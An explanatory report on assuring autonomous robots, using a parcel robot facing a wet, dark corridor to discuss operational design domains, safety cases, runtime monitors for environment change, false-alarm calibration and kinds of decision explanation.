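# Detecting Environment Change and Explaining Decisions as Evidence for the Assurance of Autonomous Robots

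## Why does a changing environment make a robot hard to approve?

An autonomous robot, such as a driverless car, inspection rover, delivery drone or hospital cart, senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions with little or no human control. Before such a robot works among people, a certifier (a regulator, an approval authority or an independent assessor) usually has to decide whether its operator may use it. The certifier cannot observe the robot's future work, so the decision rests on tests, analyses and arguments, each of which describes the robot in particular surroundings. When the surroundings change, the test results remain accurate for the conditions tested but may have little bearing on what the robot does next.

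Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, point out that designers of conventional systems rely on a human to keep watch and react safely when something unexpected happens. An autonomous robot may have nobody in that role, so its designers have to understand the hazardous situations before it starts work. Osborne and Hawkins think this could be intractable in a complex open world. According to *Handling change during operation*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a research programme at the University of York, robots can also be expected to go through more changes that nobody could predict during development than traditional systems do, including changes in the robot itself as it learns.

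### A parcel robot in an office corridor

Suppose a small wheeled robot carries parcels around an office building. Its makers designed it for dry, lit corridors and tested it there, and a certifier approved it for those conditions. One evening, a cleaner leaves a film of water on the floor of a corridor where a lamp has failed. The robot comes round the corner at its usual speed, in conditions its approval doesn't cover.

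The robot's *operating environment* is everything physical that it works in, including the corridor, the people, the water and the dark. Its *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the written set of conditions under which it is designed to work safely. For this robot, the ODD includes dry floors and working lights. The puddle and the dead lamp are examples of *environment change*, a difference between present conditions and those people assumed when they designed, tested or approved the robot.

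The term ODD comes from road vehicles. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats the engineering society SAE's definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function, including limits of environment, geography and time of day. The industry group AVSC offers a common vocabulary so that developers can describe those limits to public agencies and the public, but definitions vary. Osborne and Hawkins collected six, one of which includes everything an automotive system can be exposed to on the road. Applied to the office, that definition would put the wet corridor inside the ODD, because the robot can end up there, while SAE's would put it outside. A certifier and a developer who hold different definitions could sign the same document and disagree about what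 it permits.

Deciding how much detail an ODD needs is also difficult. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an office robot. (It uses "operational domain model" for robots in general and treats ODD as the automotive term.) Listing just "doors" is too coarse, because lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can miss a door made of translucent material. But if the engineers list every attribute of every object, there are soon too many combinations to analyse.

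Osborne and Hawkins tested the sensors of a real parcel robot at York on a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container under different lighting. No single sensor detected all three objects in all conditions. Their analysis also found that the robot would be effectively blind if a lighting failure left the light at or below 11 lux while its infrared camera was broken. The limits of an operational design domain (ODD) can therefore depend on the robot's own condition as well as on the building.

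A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks, while the robot works, whether a stated condition or assumption still holds. The parcel robot could have a light sensor with a threshold, or a monitor that detects a slippery floor by comparing how far the wheels have turned with how far the robot has moved. When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot switches to a *fallback*, a prepared safer behaviour such as slowing down, pulling over to the wall or calling for a person.

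Hawkins and colleagues call the plan behind such behaviour a minimum risk strategy, and their examples show how much it depends on the setting. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise, but a car in extreme weather cannot escape it. A drone that the wind has carried out to sea should probably not land where it is. Stopping is the obvious choice for a parcel robot, but in a dark corridor the stopped robot is a knee-high obstacle.

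A *decision explanation* is an account of why a robot took, or would refuse, one particular action. An example is "The robot slowed to walking pace because its wheels were slipping."

### The assurance case and its context

Engineers present the grounds for approval as an *assurance case*. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which describes a widely used way to diagram these cases, defines one as a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. An assurance case for safety is called a *safety case*.

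In the corridor example, the top *claim* is that the robot is acceptably safe to deliver parcels in this building. The *argument* connects that claim to narrower ones, for instance that the robot detects a person in its path and that it then stops within half a metre. The *evidence* for these narrower claims comes from detection trials with the lights on and braking trials on the corridor floor. The *context*, here the ODD, defines where all of this applies. A case may also contain assumptions, such as "Cleaners keep the floor dry while the robot is running", which the notation treats as statements deliberately left without support.

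A little physics shows what the water does to this structure. Ignoring reaction time, a robot that brakes as hard as the floor allows stops in a distance

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction between wheel and floor, and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second. With μ = 0.6 on a dry floor it stops in about 19 centimetres. If the water brings μ down to 0.15, it needs about 76 centimetres, and the claim about half a metre is false. Nobody falsified the braking trials or ran them badly. They measured a different floor.

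The failed lamp affects the case differently. Every detection trial took place in the light, so the trials give no reason to believe that the robot sees people in the dark, though they don't show that it misses them. This is the more common situation. The robot may get down the corridor without trouble, but nobody has an argument that it will. Hawkins and colleagues say that safety is no longer assured outside the defined conditions, which is more accurate than calling the robot unsafe.

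In the notation, a context or assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the claim it is attached to, so one wrong sentence about the floor can undercut every branch that relies on braking. The working group also says that drawing a case in its notation does not make the case true. The diagram lays out the reasoning so that a reader can challenge it.

Developers can address a known hazard, such as a wet floor, by testing the robot on it and including it in the operational design domain. They can't do this for every change, because the list of possible changes is endless. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can specify all the scenarios for an open environment such as an urban street. Their safety case template therefore splits the top claim in two: the robot is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context, and it remains sufficiently safe outside it.

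The claim about what happens outside the robot's defined operating environment needs evidence that the robot recognises when it is leaving that environment, that its fallback keeps the risk low, and that it can cross the boundary safely in both directions. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, asks for much the same evidence for road vehicles.

It can be hard to recognise the boundary of the conditions a robot may work in. A car can run into a flash flood without warning. If a farm robot may work in rain but not snow, it is unclear whether it may work in sleet. In other cases the robot recognises the boundary but no operator is available to take over, so carrying on is the least bad option.

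Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that a safety case is approved before deployment, but the environment keeps changing for as long as the robot is in service. They conclude that a safety case must contain evidence that the robot will continue to operate safely, and that the robot should keep checking that it meets its requirements in operation and log any violation that would invalidate the case. The monitor that does this checking therefore becomes part of what the certifier approves, and it needs its own evidence.

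### Reliability, safety and acceptability

Reliability, safety and dependability are related but distinct. *Reliability* is the likelihood that a robot does its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. The two can conflict. For example, a delivery robot that stops at every shadow may be very safe but rarely complete a delivery. *Dependability* is the broader ability to provide service that people can justifiably rely on, and it includes reliability, safety, availability and ease of repair.

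*Trust* belongs to the person, not the machine. Osborne and Hawkins quote a definition in which trust grows out of past dealings and concerns whether an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust can be misplaced, so *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, ties assurance to *trustworthiness*, meaning whether the system deserves trust.

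*Acceptability* is a judgement that the remaining risk is tolerable for a stated use in a stated environment, given the robot's benefits. Hawkins and colleagues list some reasons why no measurement can settle this judgement. People may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous machine than from an equivalent non-autonomous one, so comparing the two directly may not show whether the risk is acceptable. Autonomy also brings new risks that someone has to weigh against its benefits, which raises ethical questions. York's method starts from an agreed definition of "sufficiently safe" and does not try to resolve these issues. Hodge and colleagues add that the process for deciding when a system is safe enough varies widely between domains.

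Hawkins and colleagues observe that the people who bear the risk are often not the people who decide that it is acceptable. A car's occupants and other road users bear its risk, but the engineers who design and build it make the judgement. In the office, the person walking down the dark corridor bears the risk and has probably never seen the ODD.

### The critical barriers of 2018

In July 2018 the Assuring Autonomy International Programme described these difficulties as a set of "critical barriers". The University of York's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)*, the web version of the list, defines a barrier as a problem that must be solved for a particular system or domain to avoid outcomes such as an unsafe robot in service, a safe robot that never enters service, or a public backlash after accidents. Four of the fourteen barriers on the list apply directly to the parcel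 robot.

Under *bounding behaviour*, the programme considered robots that can operate safely within known bounds, such as those on visibility and road grip. It asked how engineers identify these limits, in design and in operation, and how they achieve and assure a safe transition before the robot reaches them. The robot must detect an approaching limit early, because an alarm that sounds once the wheels are sliding is too late, and a person called to help needs time to respond. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which human drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car after taking over.

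A robot makes many decisions a second, such as what an object is and which path to follow. The programme's entry on *explanations* raises the questions of which decisions need to be explained to users or regulators, and how to explain them effectively at that rate.

For *incident and accident investigation*, it asked what information investigators need and how regulatory frameworks can ensure that they get it. Some of that information may be stored in systems that played no direct part in the event. If the parcel robot knocked someone over, the useful facts might include when the building's lighting controller registered the dead lamp. They would certainly include the robot's *decision record*, which is the stored observations, beliefs, options and choices that an investigator can use to reconstruct what the robot did.

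*Risk acceptance* is the broadest of the four. Robots are likely to shift the balance of risk and benefit in many fields, and autonomy makes already uncertain risk estimates even less certain. The programme asked how people can estimate and communicate these risks, and how regulators and the public can come to accept them.

According to the university's page, some robots fail to gain approval because nobody knows how to overcome a barrier, while others are approved because there is no agreed way to assess them, so the rules give no grounds for refusal. The lack of an assessment method can therefore let an unsafe robot into use.

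### What approval needs from detection and from explanation

Runtime monitoring is relevant to the barrier about bounds, and decision explanation is relevant to the barriers about explanations and investigation. The Sense-Assess-eXplain project later worked on both together. Monitoring checks whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold, while explanation gives the reason for a particular action.

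Suppose the parcel robot stops at the edge of the puddle. This looks right, but a certifier who sees only the behaviour can't tell what caused it. For example, a monitor may have registered wheel slip and triggered the fallback, or the software may have mistaken a ceiling light's reflection in the water for an obstacle. In the second case the robot has no defence against wet floors, and it would drive straight on over a matt surface that gives no reflection. An explanation that names the real cause lets the certifier tell the two cases apart.

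To be approved, a robot must detect changes in its environment early enough for its fallback to work, miss few enough of them to keep the risk low, and raise few enough false alarms to remain useful. The certifier also needs evidence that the fallback is safe where the robot will use it. The robot's explanations must be faithful and suit their readers. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation names what actually produced the decision. An investigator can spend a week on a decision record, but an operator watching a robot behave oddly has only seconds. Hawkins and colleagues describe how an operator who does not understand what a safely behaving robot is doing, or why, can take control and leave it in a less safe state than before.

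A robot that can explain its decisions still needs to detect changes in its environment. In the dark half of the corridor, the robot might keep its speed and accurately explain that its camera showed a clear path. But the image was too dark to show any obstacles, and may have been an *out-of-distribution input*, sensor data unlike the data used to train the robot's vision software. A safety engineer who read the explanation the next morning might spot the problem, but the robot would have needed a monitor to detect it that evening.

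## How can a robot tell that its environment has changed?

The parcel robot's sensors measure light, distance and wheel speed. Its software has to infer from these readings whether the robot is still in the conditions it was approved for. Whether it can do so depends on where the unfamiliar situation lies.

Hodge and colleagues group data into nested regions. The outermost region, W, holds all the data the robot could encounter. Region C, inside W, holds the data that belong to the operational design domain (ODD). A machine-learning model trained for that ODD learns an approximation of C, called M, which usually misses part of C because engineers could not collect enough examples. M has gaps, marked B, where the model makes errors because of its structure or training process.

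Their examples involve a car that reads traffic signs. If its makers developed it for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside C. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images is in C but outside M. A sign in B is one the model failed to learn because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

The car could misread any of these signs, but catching the errors would take different monitors. A satellite position fix is enough to show that a car approved for Europe is in China. Position doesn't help with the rare European sign, so the car needs some measure of how unfamiliar the image is. The sign in B may look familiar, so the car would have to check the model's internal workings or the behaviour that follows.

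Datasets can include scenes outside the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images with the ODD of a camera-based landing system and found that only about 64% of the images were inside it. A model trained on the whole set would have learned from thousands of scenes outside its intended use. A detector that measures unfamiliarity would then treat those scenes as normal, so it could not be relied on to detect when the system leaves the ODD.

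### Kinds of change and their speed

Machine-learning researchers describe change in terms of probability. Let x be the sensor data and y the correct answer, such as "person" or "door". The distribution p(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer for a given input.

In a *covariate shift*, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but a person in them should still be labelled a person. Covariate shift can also come from the weather, a camera mounting that has begun to vibrate, or an owner importing a car designed for American roads into Britain.

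In a *label shift*, the mix of things p(y) changes, but each thing looks as it did before, so p(x|y) is constant. Hodge and colleagues count the arrival of a new class of object as a label shift too. In a *concept shift*, p(x) stays the same but the correct answer changes. Suppose a yellow strip on the office floor used to mark the robot lane and now marks a fire exit that must stay clear. The images look the same as before, so no detector that examines only images could find this change.

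A robot's environment can change even if the building stays the same. A cleaning robot and a delivery robot in the same hospital encounter different data because they do different jobs, and a robot that moves from working with staff to working with patients is exposed to different behaviour.

For robots that learn by trial and error, Hodge and colleagues separate shifts in what the robot observes from shifts in how the world responds to its actions. Nightfall changes the observations, while a change in tyre friction alters the response and may leave the camera image almost untouched. In the parcel robot's corridor, the dead lamp darkens the image without affecting braking. A film of clear water quadruples the stopping distance but may barely show in the image.

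Sudden changes are easier to detect than slow drift. If a lamp fails between one image and the next, a monitor can catch this by comparing each reading with a limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the corridor floor wears smooth and its friction coefficient falls from 0.6 by 0.01 a week. A monitor that raises an alarm at a drop of 0.05 will never raise one if it compares each week with the week before, but will do so in week five if it compares each week with the value at approval. In week 38, the robot's stopping distance at 1.5 metres per second passes half a metre.

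To detect drift, a monitor must keep comparing current conditions with those under which the robot was approved, because a monitor that keeps relearning what is normal will gradually come to treat the drift as normal too. Adding up small differences over time also helps, but a long running total responds slowly to a sudden change such as a failed lamp, so a robot may need both a fast monitor and a slow one. Hodge and colleagues note that most of the data-checking techniques they describe take no account of time. Drift leaves engineers time to investigate. They can also use the logged measurement as a safety performance indicator, whose violation counts against a claim in the assurance case.

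### Checking the declared conditions

The simplest monitor checks the ODD directly. Engineers express each condition as a limit on a measurable quantity, and the monitor raises an alarm when the robot's measurement is outside that limit. A rule can also combine conditions. For the York parcel robot, one rule might be "If the infrared camera has failed, the light must be above 11 lux".

Dario and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for the landing system. It describes the aircraft's position and attitude with six numbers and sets an acceptable range for each. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side. Together the ranges define a cone of acceptable approaches. Dario and colleagues assume that instruments such as satellite positioning and inertial sensors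 would supply the numbers in flight, so the monitor does not depend on the landing system's camera.

The monitor outputs an alarm and the name of the condition that failed, which makes the alarm easy to explain and act on. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can also verify the monitor, and Dario and colleagues think such monitors could be certified.

A condition check can detect a change only in a condition that someone has written down and the robot can measure. The landing system's ODD also requires clear daylight, good weather and a fully visible runway. Dario and colleagues had no weather or lighting data for their images, so their monitor checked only whether the aircraft was inside the cone. It would accept a foggy image taken from there. Adding sensors and conditions helps, and so does checking the assumptions inside the robot's decision-making software, as assumption-alignment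 tracking does.

### Measuring how unfamiliar the data are

A statistical detector learns what ordinary sensor data look like and scores each new input by how far it departs from them, so it doesn't need a list of hazards. The input may be the raw image, a few measurements of it, or its *features*, the internal numbers that a neural network computes from it.

Suppose engineers summarise each of the parcel robot's camera images by its brightness and by how many edges it contains. For a new image, let a be the number of standard deviations by which its brightness differs from the average training image, and let b be the same for edges. In the training images, brighter scenes tend to show more edges, with a correlation r of 0.8. A standard score that allows for this is the Mahalanobis distance,

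D = √[(a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)].

A well-lit image might have a = 2 and b = 2. The numerator is then 4 − 6.4 + 4 = 1.6, the denominator is 0.36, and D is about 2.1. If steam from a kitchen drifts into the corridor, it scatters the light and hides the outlines. The image is still bright, but now a = 2 and b = −2. The numerator becomes 4 + 6.4 + 4 = 14.4, and D is about 6.3. D is larger because the combination of measurements is unusual, although each measurement alone is no more extreme than in the well-lit image.

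The engineers can then use *conformal calibration* to choose a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. They run the robot 19 times in approved conditions and record the highest score in each run. Suppose the three largest are 3.4, 3.9 and 4.6. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all the runs. Two of those places are above 3.9, so a threshold of 3.9 gives a false alarm in at most 10% of ordinary runs. The steamy image scores 6.3 and triggers the alarm.

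In general, for M calibration runs and a permitted false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the score at rank (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, but the number of runs limits how low a false-alarm rate the engineers can promise. With 19 runs, the lowest rate is 1 in 20, and with 10 it is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors by how they relate to the model they protect. A *filter* uses the model's own features. This is efficient because the robot runs only one algorithm, but it ties the detector's performance to the model's. A *wrapper* is a second algorithm around the model. It gives an independent prediction, but engineers have to trade off its performance against the model's.

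The detector needs clean data from ordinary conditions. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison in which 20 detectors performed worse overall, in ways that were hard to predict, when their training data contained wrong labels. The detector outputs a score and an alarm, usually without a reason, so an operator who sees a score of 6.3 can't tell whether the corridor is full of steam or the lens is greasy. The detector also can't detect a change that doesn't affect its measurements, such as clear water on the floor or a new meaning for the yellow strip.

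### What the landing study measured

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on the same task, finding the runway in an image taken during landing. They trained a small object detector on images inside the approach cone, then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training images. The detector made errors on 20.2% of the test images, either missing the runway or drawing a box that overlapped it too little.

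One monitor was the check on the approach cone. Another, an appearance monitor, measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and rejected images with an extreme value on any of them. The last, a model monitor, recorded the network's internal values for correct detections during training and enclosed them in boxes. In use, it rejected detections whose values fell outside every box.

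With all three monitors running, the share of images with an undetected error fell from 20.2% to 10.5%. The monitors also rejected 31.1% of the images even though the detector had handled them correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that this leaves the system available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

The result looks even weaker when compared with rejecting images at random. Together the monitors rejected about 41% of the images and caught about 48% of the errors, while rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The model monitor contributed most to the improvement over chance, because 38% of the images it rejected contained errors. Of the images the cone check rejected, 22% contained errors, hardly above the 20% error rate inside the cone.

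The cone check correctly identified the images outside the cone, for which the designers had given no assurance. But it didn't predict errors, because the runway detector worked almost as well on those images as on the ones inside the cone.

In another experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the same images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness at three levels of severity. The table shows results for four of the alterations at the middle level. The rejection rates are sums of their figures.

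| Images | Runway detector made an error | Appearance monitor rejected | Model monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| Fog | 26% | 79% | 14% |
| Frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 17% |
| Defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 21% |
| Random noise | 60% | 100% | 18% |

The appearance monitor rejected every image with defocus blur or noise, so it missed no errors but left the aircraft with no images to use. Fog raised the error rate by only six percentage points, but the monitor rejected four in five foggy images. Frosted blur is the dangerous case because it nearly doubled the errors, while the rejection rate was the same as for unaltered images. Brightness, saturation, edges and entropy evidently changed too little to cross the monitor's limits. The model monitor responded weakly to all of these changes and caught only about 6% of the errors in noisy images.

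Dario and colleagues recommend running the appearance monitor first, then running the model monitor on the remaining images. That order makes sense, but with frosted blur the two monitors together still missed about 70% of the errors.

### Watching what the robot does

Other monitors check whether the robot is behaving sensibly, not whether its surroundings are familiar. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes one called Sentinel. It monitors a *policy*, the learned program that turns a robot's observations into actions, using a fast check for erratic behaviour and a slow check for lack of progress.

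The fast check compares overlapping plans. Suppose the policy plans 16 steps ahead, and the robot carries out 8 before the policy plans again. The last 8 steps of the old plan then cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one, and the two should roughly agree if the robot is working normally. A single pair of plans can differ even when nothing is wrong, since there may be equally good routes to the left and right of an obstacle. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of plans each time and measures the difference between the distributions of successive batches. It adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total crosses a conformal threshold.

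A robot can also fail while moving steadily, for instance by placing an object in the wrong spot. To detect these failures, Sentinel sends a video of the run to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The model also receives the task description, elapsed time and time limit, and classifies the run as fine or failing.

In a simulated task, two robots had to close a box. Agia changed the size and proportions of the box beyond anything in the training data, and the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. The fast check detected 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successes. Three detectors that compared image features with those of earlier successful runs caught all the failures, but they also raised an alarm in every successful run with an unfamiliar box, because they correctly detected that the box was new even when the robot could close it.

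In simulated tests where most failures were calm, the fast check detected only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model increased detection to 93% and raised the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points.

Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair into place, using ten successful and ten failed runs. The fast check caught eight failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. These results are encouraging, but the test was small. A monitor that detects only 74% of failures would still catch all ten about one time in twenty. Agia calibrated the real-world threshold on ten successful runs, which is too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9%.

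Sentinel's fast check did much worse when a rival group tested it on another policy. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) compared several monitors on simulated manipulation tasks. The check's balanced accuracy was 0.578. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. The check raised its alarms early, on average about a quarter of the way through a failed run, counting each missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. It must therefore have detected at least about three-quarters of the failures, so its balanced accuracy implies false alarms in at least about 60% of the successful runs.

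Liu and colleagues had set the permitted false-alarm rates between 5% and 25%. Some of their calibration schemes use a separate threshold for each moment of a run, so an ordinary run has many chances to cross one, which may be part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues were also promoting their own monitor. Still, a detector that worked well on the policies Agia designed it for did not work well on this one, so engineers can't assume that a published detection rate will hold for their robot.

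*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), developed largely at Siemens, needs no access to the policy. It takes the task instruction and eight successive sets of camera images, and estimates the current phase of the task, the probability of failure and the probability that the task is complete. Its developers trained it first on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then on up to 100 episodes in which people had marked the phases, failures and completions.

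RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures over 40 trials on a real two-armed robot that packed reels into a tote. The robot recovered from 13 of them and completed 35 trials. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11. The monitor never falsely triggered a recovery in either setting.

Like the policy it monitors, a learned monitor such as RoboMonitor can receive out-of-distribution inputs. Ajith and colleagues trained it on the tasks that they used to test it, and the unlabelled recordings included reel packing. Its failure detection also depended heavily on labels. On a separate benchmark, its average precision for failures, which reflects both missed failures and false alarms, rose from 46% with 52 labelled episodes to 72% with 100.

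### Task failure and environment change are different targets

Sentinel and RoboMonitor detect task failure, which can happen without any change in the environment. For example, the parcel robot may drop a parcel in a dry, well-lit corridor. The environment may also change without causing a failure, as when the robot crosses the puddle without slipping.

This affects how a certifier should read the test results. Catching 15 of 18 dropped reels does not show that a monitor can detect a wet floor. If the lighting in the packing area faded and the robot carried on packing correctly, RoboMonitor would not be expected to raise an alarm, even though nobody had tested the robot in those conditions. The feature detectors that flagged every unfamiliar box predicted failure poorly, but they would have been useful to an engineer who wanted to know when the boxes changed.

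A change monitor can give a warning while everything is still going well, but it also raises many alarms about harmless differences. A failure monitor raises fewer of these alarms, but it may respond only after something has gone wrong. A robot can recover from dropping a reel, but one that might hit a pedestrian needs a warning before the failure happens. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, that monitoring has to track physical assumptions as well as task failures.

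### What a bound on false alarms leaves out

A conformal threshold has a mathematical guarantee that a run like the calibration runs will rarely trigger the alarm. The guarantee does not cover runs unlike these, because the engineers used no such runs to set the threshold.

As an extreme example, suppose the parcel robot used a random number, drawn once per run, instead of its distance score. After calibration on 19 runs as before, it would still raise a false alarm in at most 10% of ordinary runs, but it would detect only 10% of wet floors.

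Agia says that a guarantee of detection would need calibration data from failed runs as well as successful ones. Zhou and colleagues cite visual predictors that can bound missed failures for defined outcomes, but such a bound covers only the kinds of failure in the data. A similar bound for environment change would need a sample of the changes the robot will meet, and engineers who had that sample could have designed for those conditions.

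The false-alarm guarantee no longer holds when the robot's situation differs from the calibration runs, even if the difference is harmless. A new carpet could raise the parcel robot's scores above 3.9 on every trip. The alarms would correctly indicate a change, but an operator who had been promised one false alarm in ten runs might well conclude that the monitor was broken.

Updating the robot can have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues point out that a new policy may take the robot into different states, and a new image encoder (the network that turns images into features) changes the numbers the detector receives. If an updated parcel robot drives closer to the wall, the wall fills more of its camera image, and the scores may rise even though the building hasn't changed.

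The opposite error is worse because nobody notices it. Suppose the retrained encoder produces features that vary half as much around the same average, while the monitor keeps its old statistics and its threshold of 3.9. The steamy image would now score about 3.2 instead of 6.3, and the monitor would not raise an alarm. It would also raise very few false alarms, so it would look better than before the update.

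Zhou and colleagues therefore say that engineers need evidence from the updated system to recalibrate the monitor. They warn that raising the threshold merely to reduce interruptions can hide a decline in safety. A certifier has to approve the policy and monitor together, because testing a monitor with one version of the policy provides only weak evidence about how the same monitor will perform with the next version.

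### Why most alarms can be false

Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to write detection requirements as numbers, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust detector". But even a monitor that meets a demanding requirement can produce mostly false alarms if real changes are rare.

Suppose a monitor judges sensor data in short windows. A real change is present in 1 window out of 1,000. The monitor detects 95% of changes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the ordinary windows. In 100,000 windows:

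- 100 contain a change, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95 of them;
- 99,900 are ordinary, and the monitor raises an alarm in 999 of them.

That makes 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are true. So only about 9% of the alarms point to a real change.

RoboMonitor takes 180 to 200 milliseconds to process a window. At that speed, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per window would raise a false alarm about every 20 seconds. It therefore matters whether a stated rate applies to each window or, like Sentinel's bound, to a whole run.

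The robot can reduce false alarms by waiting for two alarms in a row. If the change lasts at least two windows and errors in successive windows are independent, about 90% of these double alarms would be true. In practice the errors are rarely independent, because glare that causes an error in one window is usually still there in the next. This makes the improvement smaller, and waiting for the second alarm still delays detection by one window.

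Another option is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. If the parcel robot slows slightly at a weak alarm and stops only at a strong one, a false alarm delays it by a few seconds. Engineers can tolerate a low proportion of true alarms when the response causes little disruption. If every alarm stops the robot and calls someone from another floor, the staff will soon find a way to switch the monitor off.

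### Time to respond and somewhere safe to go

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Physical AI* that how much warning a fallback needs depends on the physical process. For example, a robot can plan its task slowly but must correct a slipping contact quickly.

Comparisons of accuracy can hide how late a monitor raises the alarm. In one of the simulated tests by Liu and colleagues, a monitor called FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, against 0.77 for their own monitor, ReAP. But FIPER's first alarm came, on average, 81% of the way through a failed run, and ReAP's came at 33%. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. ReAP raises the alarm earlier because it predicts what the robot's next actions will lead to, but its training requires examples of failed runs, which may be expensive or dangerous to collect. Which monitor is better depends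 on how much time the robot needs to recover.

In Agia's tests, first published in a 2024 conference paper, the vision-language model GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. At 1.5 metres per second, the parcel robot covers 21 metres in that time, probably the whole corridor. That delay is too long for avoiding a person, but acceptable for noticing that a chair has not moved. A dedicated model can be much faster, as RoboMonitor's 0.2 seconds shows.

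The fallback also has to be physically possible when the alarm comes. Zhou and colleagues observe that backup controllers work only from a state the robot can recover from. Returning to an earlier version of the software, a common fallback for computer systems, doesn't fix a mechanical fault or restore lost friction. A high detection rate therefore can't replace evidence that the fallback works.

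For a landing aircraft, rejecting a camera image is harmless if another instrument can supply the position or if the pilots can fly by eye. A rejection is also much easier to handle 3 nautical miles out than at the near end of the approach cone, about 150 metres from the runway. At 70 metres per second, a typical airliner's approach speed, the aircraft would cover that distance in about two seconds.

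The parcel robot has a more awkward problem because its fallback is braking, which relies on the grip that the wet floor has reduced. On the wet floor at 1.5 metres per second, a monitor that takes 0.2 seconds adds 30 centimetres to the 76-centimetre braking distance, so the robot stops after 1.06 metres. To stop within half a metre, the limit claimed in its safety case, it could travel at no more than about 0.95 metres per second when the monitor begins its check. A wheel-slip monitor would respond too late for that, so the robot needs to slow down before it reaches the puddle, using either another sensor that detects the water ahead or a warning from the cleaner that the floor is wet.

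## How can a robot explain one of its decisions?

Suppose the parcel robot receives a warning that the floor is wet and slows down before it reaches the puddle, and someone waiting for a parcel asks why. Which answer is useful depends on what that person wants to know.

### Questions a person may ask

A robot can answer "Why did you slow down?" by giving a cause, such as the wet floor. If the question is "Why did you slow down instead of taking the other corridor?", it also needs to explain why it didn't take the detour. To answer "What would have made you keep your speed?", it needs to identify a change in the circumstances. "Why won't you use the ramp?" is about something the robot has not tried, so its records contain no event to look up.

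Plain "why" questions usually imply a comparison too. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) adopts the psychologist Denis Hilton's view that every "why" has an implicit "rather than". In its example, somebody asks why a car took road A. Any other route would have taken longer, so the explanation is that road A saved time.

Researchers call the action that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. A question that compares the two is *contrastive*. A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have produced the foil. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this change can be to the robot's goal as well as its surroundings. If the robot assumes the wrong foil, its answer can be true but useless. For example, someone who wants to know why the robot slowed down rather than stopped learns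 little from hearing that the floor is wet.

The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) distinguishes local questions about one decision from global questions about how a robot decides in general. Explaining one decision answers a local question. Certifiers often have global questions, such as whether the robot always slows on wet floors, and an explanation of one decision is weak evidence for answering them.

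### Who needs the answer

An operator who sees the robot stop in a doorway has to know within seconds whether to step in. A short message such as "Wheels slipping, waiting for help" may be enough. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) says that a robot may need to give less detail in an emergency, because a long explanation uses up time that people need to avert the danger.

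A developer needs to know which component produced the behaviour and what values that component was using. A certifier wants to know whether the robot would obey its safety rules in situations that haven't happened yet. After an event, an investigator has to trace each reason back to an earlier one. For example, the robot hit someone because its software registered the corridor as clear, the software did that because the camera image was black, and the image was black because the lamp had failed.

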